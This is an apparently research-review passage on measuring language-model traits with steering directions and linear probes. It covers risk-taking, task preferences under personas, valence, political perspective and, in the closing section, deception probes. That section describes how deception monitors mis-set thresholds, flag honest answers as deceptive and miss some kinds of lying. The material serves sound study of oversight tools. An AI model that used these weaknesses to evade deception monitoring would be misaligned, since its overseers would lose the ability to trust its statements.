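The first questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", and none about risk. In people, risk-taking goes with higher extraversion and openness and lower neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the researchers used this pattern to combine the five scales. The second questionnaire, DOSPERT, is much closer in content to the two tasks. It has respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income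 at the horse races.

### Four sources for a risk direction

Kocielnik and colleagues built directions by nine methods, which they grouped by the source of the contrast:

- **Task instructions.** One method contrasts an order to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible with an order to be extremely cautious. Another contrasts statements of intent to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy.
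- **The model's own choices.** The researchers ranked boards by how many cards the model expected to turn, then contrasted its activations on the boards at the top and bottom of the ranking. No text about risk-taking is involved.
- **Risk descriptions.** These contrast people who gamble, skydive or seek thrills with people who avoid such things. They don't mention the two tasks.
- **Big Five profiles.** These contrast personalities, for example outgoing and careless with reserved and organised, and never mention risk.

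Most of the methods use the difference of means. The methods based on task instructions and on the model's own choices have separate versions for cards and balloons, since instructions and choices both refer to a task. The researchers compared the result of adding each direction to a band of middle layers with the result of subtracting it, and called the difference the swing. They scaled the amount added or subtracted by how much the model's activations normally vary along the direction.

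To judge whether a swing was large, they compared it with the swings from eight random directions in the same model. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. They repeated each test under 20 conditions, which varied the layers, how the direction was constructed, and an unrelated role given to the model, such as makeup artist.

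The comparison with random directions matters because some models are easier to move than others. In the card task, the swings from the nine methods varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random directions also moved Qwen more. Based on the published spreads, a swing in log-odds has to exceed roughly 0.24 in Qwen, but only 0.05 in Ministral, to count as an effect rather than noise. Adjusting for random directions works well for three of the four measures. On the fourth, DOSPERT, the models that responded most to the constructed directions were not the ones that responded most to random ones, so comparisons between models are less reliable.

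### Which directions changed choices

The table gives the median swing for each source, in standard deviations of the random swings.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

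The last two sources together cover five methods. Across four models and two tasks, that makes 40 combinations, and none had an effect on behaviour that met the criterion. When the two questionnaires replaced the two tasks, 31 of the 40 combinations met it. Pushing a model towards the description of a risk-taker usually changed what it said about itself, but changed its choices only about as much as a random push would.

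At higher doses, a few of these directions affected choices, but not always as intended. One direction, derived from descriptions that include betting a large sum on a single hand of cards, made Qwen more cautious in the card task at twice the standard dose and above. At still higher doses, it made three models, including Qwen, take more risks in the balloon task. The average effect on behaviour stayed within the range produced by random directions up to eight times the standard dose.

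Because steering might be too weak to convey a description, the researchers also gave the models the same texts as system prompts, which typically had effects 11 times as large as steering at the standard dose. Behaviour still accounted for only about 15% of the combined movement in behaviour and self-report when the text described a person, compared with 51% when it gave task instructions. Descriptions of risk-takers thus seem to influence these choices much less than questionnaire answers, whether delivered by steering or system prompt.

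Directions from the model's own choices had the opposite pattern. All 16 combinations met the criterion for behaviour, but their typical effect on self-report was no larger than that of random directions. The effect on behaviour was specific to the task. One direction from card choices produced a swing of 0.85 in the log-odds of a risky answer on the card task, enough to take an evenly balanced model from about 40% to 60% risky answers, but a swing of only 0.12 on the balloon task. The matching direction from balloon choices produced a swing of 1.63 for balloons and 0.03 for cards. Across both methods and all four models, the effect of such directions on the other task was only 7% as large as on their own (95% interval 3% to 13%).

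These directions may transfer so badly because they are made by contrasting boards on which a model turns many cards with boards on which it turns few. A sensible player turns more cards when the odds are good, so the direction may represent how favourable a board looks to the model. A cautious model and a reckless one could both have such a direction, and their average scores along it would not necessarily show which model is more reckless.

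### Removing surface cues

Only the directions from task instructions moved both behaviour and self-report. They met the criterion in 11 of 16 combinations for behaviour and 24 of 32 for self-report. However, they might represent "give a large number" more than "take risks", because an instruction to take maximum risks also told the model to flip as many cards as possible.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve further directions from surface features. One contrasts "always turn over many cards" with "always turn over few cards". Others capture large numbers in unrelated questions, the wording of the tasks, the format of a rating scale and agreement with questionnaire items. They then subtracted whatever each risk direction shared with these twelve, an operation called projection removal:

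v′ = v − Σᵢ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

Here v is the original direction. The vectors qᵢ have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and together span the surface features. The product v · qᵢ measures how far v extends along qᵢ. After the subtraction, v′ is at right angles to every surface feature.

For example, let v = (0.3, 0.95) and let the only surface feature be q = (1, 0). Then v · q = 0.3, and removing the surface feature gives v′ = (0.3, 0.95) − 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.95), which is about 5% shorter than v. If the model's answer is five times as sensitive to the first number as to the second, the effect of steering falls from 5 × 0.3 + 0.95 = 2.45 to 0.95, a loss of 61%. Similarly, in the real results, removing 5% of the length of a task-instruction direction removed 59% of its effect on behaviour.

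With all twelve surface features removed, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), or 14% with a different way of averaging. By either estimate, the remaining effect was too small to meet the criterion at any dose. Task instructions kept more of their effect on self-report, about 65%. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

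Cues about quantity accounted for most of the effect. By itself, the direction for turning many cards shifted results on the card task about 1.5 times as much as the direction from the order to take maximum risks. A contrast that changed the objects in a sentence but not their number had no more effect than random directions, which suggests that the effect came from quantity rather than card-game vocabulary.

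Quantity may not be only a surface cue here. Taking more risk in the card task means turning more cards, so removing "many cards" may also remove part of a real tendency to take risks, which would make the 32% too low. The figure could also be too high, because twelve directions can't cover every surface feature. A task in which the riskier answer is the smaller number, such as choosing how many cards to leave face down, would help separate risk-taking from quantity.

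### Separate directions for reports and choices

Directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. The absolute cosine similarity between two directions was on average 0.41 higher when both affected the same kind of outcome than when one affected behaviour and the other self-report. The sources of the two directions explained 60% of the variation in similarity, while the model in which the researchers measured it explained less than 1%.

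The significance test for this pattern is weak. Seven directions can be relabelled in only 21 ways, so the p-value could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, and every model gave that minimum. The consistency across models is more persuasive, and projection removal supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed everything that the task-instruction directions shared with the directions from risk descriptions and Big Five profiles, 97% of their effect on behaviour remained, compared with 92% for directions from the model's own choices.

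Nearly perpendicular directions can still depend on the same later steps of computation. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve surface features from the models' activations at every layer, rather than from the steering direction. Steering then had almost no effect on self-report, whereas removing twelve random directions made little difference to steering's effect. Different self-report directions may all rely on whatever the models use to turn an internal state into a rating. But removing the surface features also changed the models' ratings without steering, so it may simply have disrupted their ability to answer.

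The researchers could move self-report and behaviour together or in opposite ways in all four models by combining the two kinds of direction. Agreement between a model's self-report and behaviour is therefore weak evidence that one disposition produces both.

### A direction from preferences in Gemma

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had earlier built a risk direction from the choices of one model, Gemma 2 9B. They offered it pairs of gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. After 3,000 rounds, the gambles that had survived most often were the ones the model most preferred.

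This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution that cannot be observed directly. It assumes that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π is how strongly the model favours a gamble. If π is three times as high for the new gamble, the model chooses it 75% of the time. In the long run, the chain then visits each gamble in proportion to π.

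Zhu and colleagues next recorded the model's activations as it judged each gamble's appeal in one word. They fitted a lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, to predict π from the activations, and used the weights as a steering direction. For a second direction, they used the same gambles but asked the model for the most it would pay to play each one. The third direction was the difference between the mean activation for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and the mean for words such as "safety" and "caution".

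The main test had four choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. In the first, the model could take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. The second offered a small chance of a gain, and the other two repeated these problems with losses instead of gains. Steering along either of the two directions derived from the model's preferences made it choose the gamble more or less often, as intended. Steering along the direction derived from words had little effect.

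The directions also changed the model's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how risky 150 activities were. The direction from repeated choices had the largest effect. The direction from stated prices did better than the one from words when the researchers added it, but worse when they subtracted it. The advantage of preference-based directions is therefore clearer for choices than for ratings.

Several features of the design limit what the results can show. Zhu and colleagues used the same four choices to pick the best layer and to measure the effect, and they describe no comparison with random directions. They randomised the order of the gambles when they elicited preferences, but don't say whether they did so in the four test choices. Their example of a test prompt has the gamble as option A. If all the test prompts did, a push towards the letter A would look like a push towards risk. They also tried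 a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, but it always chose the gamble in the four test choices, so steering could not make it do so more often and had almost no effect.

The direction also may not represent an attitude to risk. Any model that prefers more money to less should favour gambles with a high chance of $100, whether it is cautious or reckless, so a direction fitted to these preferences may largely represent how good a gamble is. Similarly, the card-task directions may represent how good a board is.

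### Do the two studies conflict?

They mostly agree on choices. In both, directions derived from a model's own decisions changed similar decisions, while directions derived from words or descriptions hardly changed them. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), a study of slot machines and investment choices, has a similar result. A direction derived from the model's own bets changed its wagers, but a direction for reading risk from its activations did not.

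Walsh and Barkett also started from labels on text, which marked whether a story's gains and losses were settled. Adding their direction and subtracting it both raised the average wager slightly, whereas adding and subtracting a direction that controls wagers would have opposite effects. A closely related direction had a small effect on the judgement it was built for. Adding it raised the share of stories that the model called settled from 14% to 20%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12%.

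The two studies seem to disagree about how far an effect spreads, possibly because their questionnaires measure different things. Zhu and colleagues found that a direction from gambles also changed ratings of how risky everyday activities are. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions from card or balloon choices barely changed answers about how likely the respondent is to do such activities. Some activities appear in both questionnaires, such as passing off someone else's work as one's own, but a model could change its rating of an activity's risk without changing its stated willingness to do it.

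For Gemma, the direction from repeated choices worked best at layer 39 on choices and at layer 8 on ratings. These are two different vectors from the same fitting procedure, so their effects do not show that one internal quantity influences both choices and ratings. In the other four models, a direction typically had almost nothing in common with the version eight layers away. Large doses add to the doubt, because even random directions disturbed the questionnaires five to nine times as much at eight times the standard dose as at the standard dose.

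The tests of transfer also differed in difficulty. The Gemma direction came from choices between gambles with stated odds, and its main test used the same kind of choice with different amounts of money. Going from the card task to the balloon task changes the odds from known to unknown and also changes what the numbers in the answer mean. Testing the Gemma direction on both tasks, with random directions for comparison, would show whether it transfers further.

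### What a "risk" probe would measure

These results suggest that what a "risk" probe measures depends on the kind of outcome and the task used to build it. A probe trained on descriptions of bold and cautious people will probably track what models say about themselves, while one trained on card choices may track only card choices. Neither could show what share of 200 models are risk-seeking in general, because behavioural tests of risk also have little in common across models.

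The replies used to build a direction may not show what it represents. One of the risk-description directions came from replies the models gave while playing a bold or a cautious character. The bold replies sounded spontaneous and disorganised, partly because several of the questions were about planning and deadlines. Yet steering towards the bold replies raised the models' self-ratings on all the Big Five scales, including conscientiousness. A probe along this direction could therefore be measuring a general readiness to claim traits, so establishing construct validity requires checking for such side effects.

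A better probe would be trained on choices from several tasks and tested on whether it predicts behaviour in a task left out of training. To measure willingness to take risks, its training data should contrast bolder and more cautious choices at the same odds. The copies of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained to have different levels of risk aversion would provide this contrast, because researchers can give them identical gambles.

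However, steering results do not establish how well a probe would work. A score along a description-based direction might correlate with risk-taking across models even though steering along that direction does not change their choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, so honesty or altruism could have a different structure. Their tasks involve single decisions, and an agent that acts over many steps may behave differently. They measured the effects of steering within each model but did not test whether models with higher scores take more risks. Four models would be too few for that test, because a correlation across them would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

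## Task preferences, personas and people described in the prompt

Researchers have also probed a broader disposition than risk-taking, a model's preference for some tasks over others. A model might choose a maths problem over a short story whenever a user offers both. Gilg and colleagues built a probe that predicts such choices well in two models and steers them almost completely in one. Few probes of dispositions are as well supported within a single model. But the preferences change when the model adopts another persona, so it is unclear what one score for a whole model would describe.

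### From choices to utilities

An earlier post from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the method for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. Each prompt offered two tasks, and the model had to name one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included real users' requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers assumed that each task has a utility μ, which measures how much the model favours it, and that

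P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the favoured task an 84% chance.

The fitting procedure infers the gaps between tasks' utilities from the model's choices. If the model picks task A over task B in 8 of 10 trials, the most likely gap between their utilities is 0.84, because Φ(0.84) = 0.8. If it also picks B over C in 8 of 10 trials, the gap between A and C should be 1.68, so the model should pick A over C about 95% of the time. With thousands of tasks, the procedure searches for the utilities that make all the observed choices most likely. Each task had about 15 comparisons, mostly with tasks of similar utility. In three repetitions, the new utilities correlated with the originals at 0.94.

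The formula does not fix a zero point for utility. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged and predicts the same choices, so a model's average utility means nothing by itself. A survey could instead compare differences, such as the difference in average utility between harmful and harmless requests in a shared set of tasks. But larger differences may reflect more consistent choices rather than stronger preferences, as with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios.

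### Predicting choices from one task at a time

To build the probe, the researchers showed Gemma each task alone and recorded the activation in layer 31 of 62 at the token that opens the model's turn. They fitted a ridge regression from these activations to the utilities of the 10,000 tasks. They then collected choices on 4,000 new tasks and fitted separate utilities to those choices. They used half of the new tasks to set the ridge penalty, and the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.86 on the other half. The probe also correctly predicted 77% of the model's choices between two tasks. The model chooses almost at random between some pairs, so no probe could predict every choice.

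The probe seems to detect more than a task's topic. Gemma tends to choose maths and fiction and avoid harmful requests, so a topic detector would predict many of its choices. But when the researchers tested the probe on a topic left out of training, the correlation fell only to 0.82. A probe trained on the output of a small text-encoding model reached just 0.35 on new topics.

In a third comparison, the researchers trained a probe on the activations of Gemma's base version to predict the choices of the assistant version. It reached a correlation of 0.63, although it did much worse on new topics than on familiar ones. Because one model's activations can predict another model's preferences fairly well, a survey can't rely on a good fit alone to show that a probe measures the preferences of the model whose activations it uses.

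Gilg and colleagues later repeated the work with 6,000 tasks and added a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probes' predictions correlated with utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. Both probes outperformed a text-encoding model that was much stronger than the one in the first comparison.

Both probes also separated true statements from false ones, although they were trained on task preferences. The gap was 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence that the probe has found a general sense of good and bad. But it also means that the probes don't isolate task preference, so two models in a survey could score differently because they like different tasks or because they represent truth differently.

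### Steering in Gemma but not in Qwen

The first steering results, reported in the earlier post, were modest. On 300 pairs of tasks between which Gemma was undecided, adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%. Random directions had no measurable effect on average.

Steering at an earlier layer, 23, worked far better. When Gemma answered at all, its probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.01 with steering against that task to about 0.99 with steering towards it. The result held even for pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. Gilg and colleagues chose the maximum steering strength after seeing these results, and some of the tasks had also appeared in the pairs used to choose the layer. Neither is likely to explain such a large effect, since random directions of the same size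 again had no effect.

The probe predicted best at layer 32, but steering worked best at a different layer. Steering at layers beyond 35 had little effect. A researcher who tested steering only at the most predictive layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a direction plays little part in choices.

The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate for Qwen than for the other model. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in such a network. Two models are too few to show which result is typical.

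### How preferences change with the persona

Gilg and colleagues also measured Gemma's preferences while it played six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The default assistant, which has no persona prompt, showed similar preferences when they added "You are a helpful assistant", with utilities that correlated with the originals at 0.975.

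The evil character's preferences have a weak negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.146). If the probe trained on the assistant captured only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with the evil character's utilities at about the same level. They instead correlated at +0.243. Probes beat the equivalent baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, so the personas seem to share some of their internal representation of preference.

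A correlation of 0.243 still accounts for only 6% of the variance in the evil character's utilities. The earlier post found a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist with the same name and a similar description. Its probe used a slightly different token and layer, and different tasks, so the result for this persona may depend on such details. The first probe did better on more ordinary characters, with correlations of 0.74 for a practical man from Iowa and 0.73 for a literary aesthete who detests maths.

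The probe tracked smaller changes in preference even better. After an instruction such as "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about the named subject correlated at 0.95 with changes in Gemma's choices. Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which described either a love or a dislike of some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's score changed more for the task matching that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

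A persona can even reverse the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless answers. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma completed answers to harmful requests and to matching harmless ones. When Gemma was the assistant, the probe scored the harmful answers 4.52 points lower on average. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on text encodings scored the harmful answers lower in both cases. The reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap shrank without changing sign.

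Probes also carry over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training persona's preferences, but only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing. With 2,000 training tasks in total, raising the number of training personas from one to four increased average transfer to other personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

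### Personas built in by training

Survey populations contain many fine-tuned copies of the same base model, so changes made by training matter more than changes made by a prompt. The evidence on training changes is conflicting. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to 11 copies that other researchers had trained to have a particular character, such as being sarcastic or loving. At the best layer for each of the 11 copies, the probe predicted the copy's preferences better than the original model's preferences did.

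They then trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist. A new probe trained on each version predicted that version's preferences, with correlations of 0.94 for the default assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. Neither probe worked on the other version. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's.

The two cases differ in model, size and training, so the reason for the failure is unknown. A tester who applied the assistant's probe to both versions would get a score for the sadist that is almost unrelated to its choices. Fitting a new probe would solve this, but it requires the choice data the probe was supposed to replace.

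### One score or a distribution

One score for Gemma therefore describes only its default assistant. That may be enough for some surveys, but learning how a model behaves across its actual uses requires scores from several contexts.

The invented scores below come from a risk probe applied to three models under three prompts. Higher scores mean more risk-seeking.

| Model | Cautious adviser | No persona | Reckless trader | Mean |
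|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The total variation among the nine scores, measured as the sum of squared distances from their mean of 5, is 64. Differences between the models' means contribute 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6, and differences between the contexts' means contribute 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. The remaining 4 comes from the models responding differently to the same change of context.

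| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 9% |
| Contexts | 54 | 84% |
| Models responding differently to contexts | 4 | 6% |

Context matters most here, as persona did in EigenBench. If a score above 7 counts as risk-seeking, all the models are risk-seeking under the trader prompt and none are under the other two. A survey that used only the trader prompt would also find no differences between the models. Model A has the lowest mean but changes the most, so it may need the closest monitoring if users can choose its persona.

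A better report would give each model's mean and its spread over a published set of contexts, along with the split of variance. The split depends on which contexts the tester chooses. If the aim is to describe models in use, the tester should weight each context by how common it is in real conversations.

### A causal test in seven models

Steering experiments usually cover one or two models, so they don't show how common an effect is. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran the same test on seven open-weight models from five families. For each model, they built a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) using the difference of means between short passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. They also removed directions along which neutral passages varied a lot.

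In the main test, a model had a conversation about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". It visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about each visit, without any steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only during the visits to one zone. They then turned steering off and had the model choose the zone in which to continue. The text was identical in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

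Berg and Kaiser measured how much steering changed the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two zone names.

Positive steering made models favour the steered zone, and negative steering made them avoid it, in proportion to the dose. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, including Qwen3-14B, but not in the larger Qwen3-32B or in Gemma-3-27B. When Berg and Kaiser combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, that result came entirely from the question about avoidance.

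This is better evidence of generality than a test on a single model, but it can't be used to rank the models. Each model had its own direction and its own maximum dose, which Berg and Kaiser set at the strongest level that still left the text coherent, so a larger effect in one model could reflect a stronger dose.

In the base version of OLMo-2-32B, hidden valence had almost no influence on choice. The influence was still small after training on example answers and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Yet the valence directions were almost identical at every stage, which suggests that the base model already represented the difference between good and bad states. A valence probe could therefore give the base and final versions similar scores even though they behave differently. This failure of measurement invariance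 would mislead a survey that included both base models and assistants.

The state also did not seem specific to the model. Some conversations described visits by a person called Maya instead of by the model. In the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested, steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits, so the valence apparently became attached to the zone. Berg and Kaiser add that their results don't establish whether the models experience anything.

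### Traits with no usable direction

Researchers cannot always build a direction for a trait, as those in the studies above did. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build directions for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover four areas, including a clinician's manner and an agent's conduct during a task. For each trait, the researchers told a model to display it in some answers and not in others, then used the difference of means as the direction. A language model rated how strongly each trait appeared in the outputs, from 0 to 100, before and after steering.

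They sorted the traits into three categories:

- **Natural** traits have a rating of at least 70 without steering and gain no more than 10 points from it.
- **Steerable** traits start below 70 and gain at least 10 points.
- **Intractable** traits start below 70 and gain no more than 10 points, or the method yields no usable contrast.

| Area | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
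|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and character | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agent | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Total | 24, 28, 1 | 29, 18, 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out one more intractable trait, "evil". The model refused to write evil answers when the instructions used that word, so there were no positive examples to average. For the other intractable traits, a researcher may have a direction but find that steering along it does little. Such a direction could still produce probe scores, though their meaning would be doubtful.

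The categories are rough, because moving the 10-point limit to 5 or 15 changes the labels of up to 10 traits per model. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so it rated its own answers. They also did not compare their directions with random ones.

A model can have a trait even when no direction for it has been found. Zeng and colleagues found a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and this version did write evil answers. When they added the direction for evil from this version to the original model, the original's average evil rating reached 62 at the best layer. Borrowing a direction this way can fill a gap in a survey, but it assumes the direction means the same thing in both versions. That assumption failed for the preference probe in the sadistic Qwen.

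### The bias from dropping unscored models

Dropping models with missing scores is the simplest option, but it isn't harmless, because the scores don't go missing at random. A model can lack a score because it refused to write evil answers, and that refusal is itself evidence about its character.

Suppose 50 of 200 models refuse to supply examples, so only 150 get a score. The probe correctly identifies 30 of the 150, or 20%, as willing to help with serious harm. Only two of the 50 that refused would help, so the true share is 32 out of 200, or 16%. Leaving out the models that refused therefore overstates the share. Leaving out a model can also make the population look safer than it is, if that model is so reckless that it never writes a cautious answer and so can't supply cautious examples.

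Without any information about the 50 refusers, the tester can only give limits on the share of all 200 models that would help. If none of the refusers would help, the share is 30/200 = 15%, and if all of them would, it is 80/200 = 40%. Behavioural tests can narrow this range. If the tester picks 20 of the 50 at random and finds one that would help, the estimated rate among refusers is 5%, and the estimate for the whole population is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 16%. Testers should therefore report how many models have no score and why, and reserve some behavioural tests for those models.

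### Probes that read other people's traits

A probe can also score every model without measuring anything about the models themselves. The clearest cases involve people described in the prompt, one of the three things a score may reflect. One example is the 14-variant questionnaire study, in which models answered on behalf of students.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write statements by named American politicians. The 552 names came from the Congress of 2019 to 2021 and included the President. Each politician had a standard ideology score based on voting records, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers fitted a ridge probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to predict this score, and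 tested it on politicians left out of the fitting.

The best head in each model ranked the politicians with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with only about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The probes also worked for news outlets. When the prompt asked for a statement from an outlet, the averaged predictions of the 32 best heads correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant.

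These are good results for a probe of the speaker's politics, but they don't measure the politics of the three models. Changing the name in the prompt changes the score even though the model stays the same. Averaging over all 552 names would not help, because each probe learned to reproduce the same 552 labels. A liberal-leaning model and a conservative-leaning one would both score roughly the politicians' average.

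Probes come closer to measuring a model's own political slant when the prompt names no speaker. Kim and colleagues applied their probes to essays on issues such as immigration and found a possible conservative leaning in the Mistral model. To use the probes to compare models, they would need to check the scores against independent ratings of essays from many models.

The second case concerns risk, so it could easily be mistaken for a measure of a model's own risk attitude. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict people's decisions. They collected data from 601 people, who each completed several of 12 tasks, including gambles and bargaining games. The model reads one person's choices in one task and predicts that person's choices in another.

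The researchers then fitted a linear probe to predict each person's risk preference in a card game from the model's activations. Their plot shows people in rough order from cautious to bold along the probe's direction. The order was visible even when the record came from a different game, in which the options' payoffs drift over time. It became clearer when the prompt also described the card game but still included none of the person's choices in it.

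For tasks about risk and delayed rewards, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of separate, non-linear probes from 0.53 to 0.75 when the record came from a different task of the same kind. When the record came from the same task, accuracy was 0.76 both before and after fine-tuning. Asano and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model carries information about a person from one task to another.

This network has a different risk score for each person whose choices it reads. Its average score depends on which people are in the sample, so a group of bold participants would make the model look risk-seeking. A tester can check this by keeping the model fixed and changing the person in the prompt. If the score changes with the person, survey prompts should not describe anyone, and the validation should use choices the model makes as itself.

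## Deception probes: what their scores respond to

The usual deception probe is trained to distinguish whether a model received an honest or a dishonest instruction before the same statement of fact. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, using the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and a dishonest version with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Such a probe can measure how deceptive a model is only if little else affects its score.

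### How the standard probe works

Researchers insert each statement as the model's reply instead of having the model write it, and they cut it short at a point such as "The blue whale is the". They score a new response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold that only 1% of harmless answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests, were meant to exceed. They reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by following the released code where it differed from the described method. When they calculated the threshold as described, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

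The released code pooled the token scores from all harmless answers and took the 99th percentile. The described method first averages the scores within each answer, then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. The two thresholds can differ a lot if, for example, short answers have high scores. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and the other five have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. The short answers supply only about 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled threshold is below 1. All five short answers exceed it, which makes the false-positive rate at least 5% instead of 1%. A threshold that is too low also inflates the detection rate for deceptive responses, but it doesn't affect the AUROC.

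### The choice of instructions

The wording of the instructions strongly affects how well a probe works. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, which differ in their instruction pair, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers in Gemma.

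The subject of the training facts explained just 2.5%. *Rift* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared. Transfer between topics is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on other kinds of deception.

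To test other kinds of deception, the 2,000-probe study used instruction pairs written for 16 types, including white lies, bluffs and concealment. It evaluated the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Single pair with the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 deception types for each dataset | 0.797 |

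Using a better universal probe thus gained only 0.032, while matching the probe to each dataset gained 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset using the same data they scored it on, and that would produce some gain by luck alone.

Two checks suggest that some of the gain is real. The probe that was best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the types, compared with about 3 types by chance.

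Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instruction pairs on over 30 open-weight models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. The median fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Of the 32 models in their published results, 10 improved and 19 got worse. Their test mixed many motives for lying, so the results are evidence that the varied pairs don't produce a better universal probe. They don't show whether matching a probe to one type of deception helps.

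The largest gain from matching came on a part of MASK where the standard pair had an AUROC of 0.374, meaning that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suspect that the standard probe responds to behaviour improper for the role. In a survey of models, such a probe could give the highest deception scores to those that refuse to lie for an employer.

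### One trait or several

If different kinds of deception need different detectors, a single score may miss some kinds. A model could have a low score on a probe for overt lies and still conceal important facts. But the 16 types may not be 16 separate traits, because the probes formed four clusters when the researchers correlated their scores across all the test responses. One cluster contained six types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probe for counterfeiting formed its own cluster.

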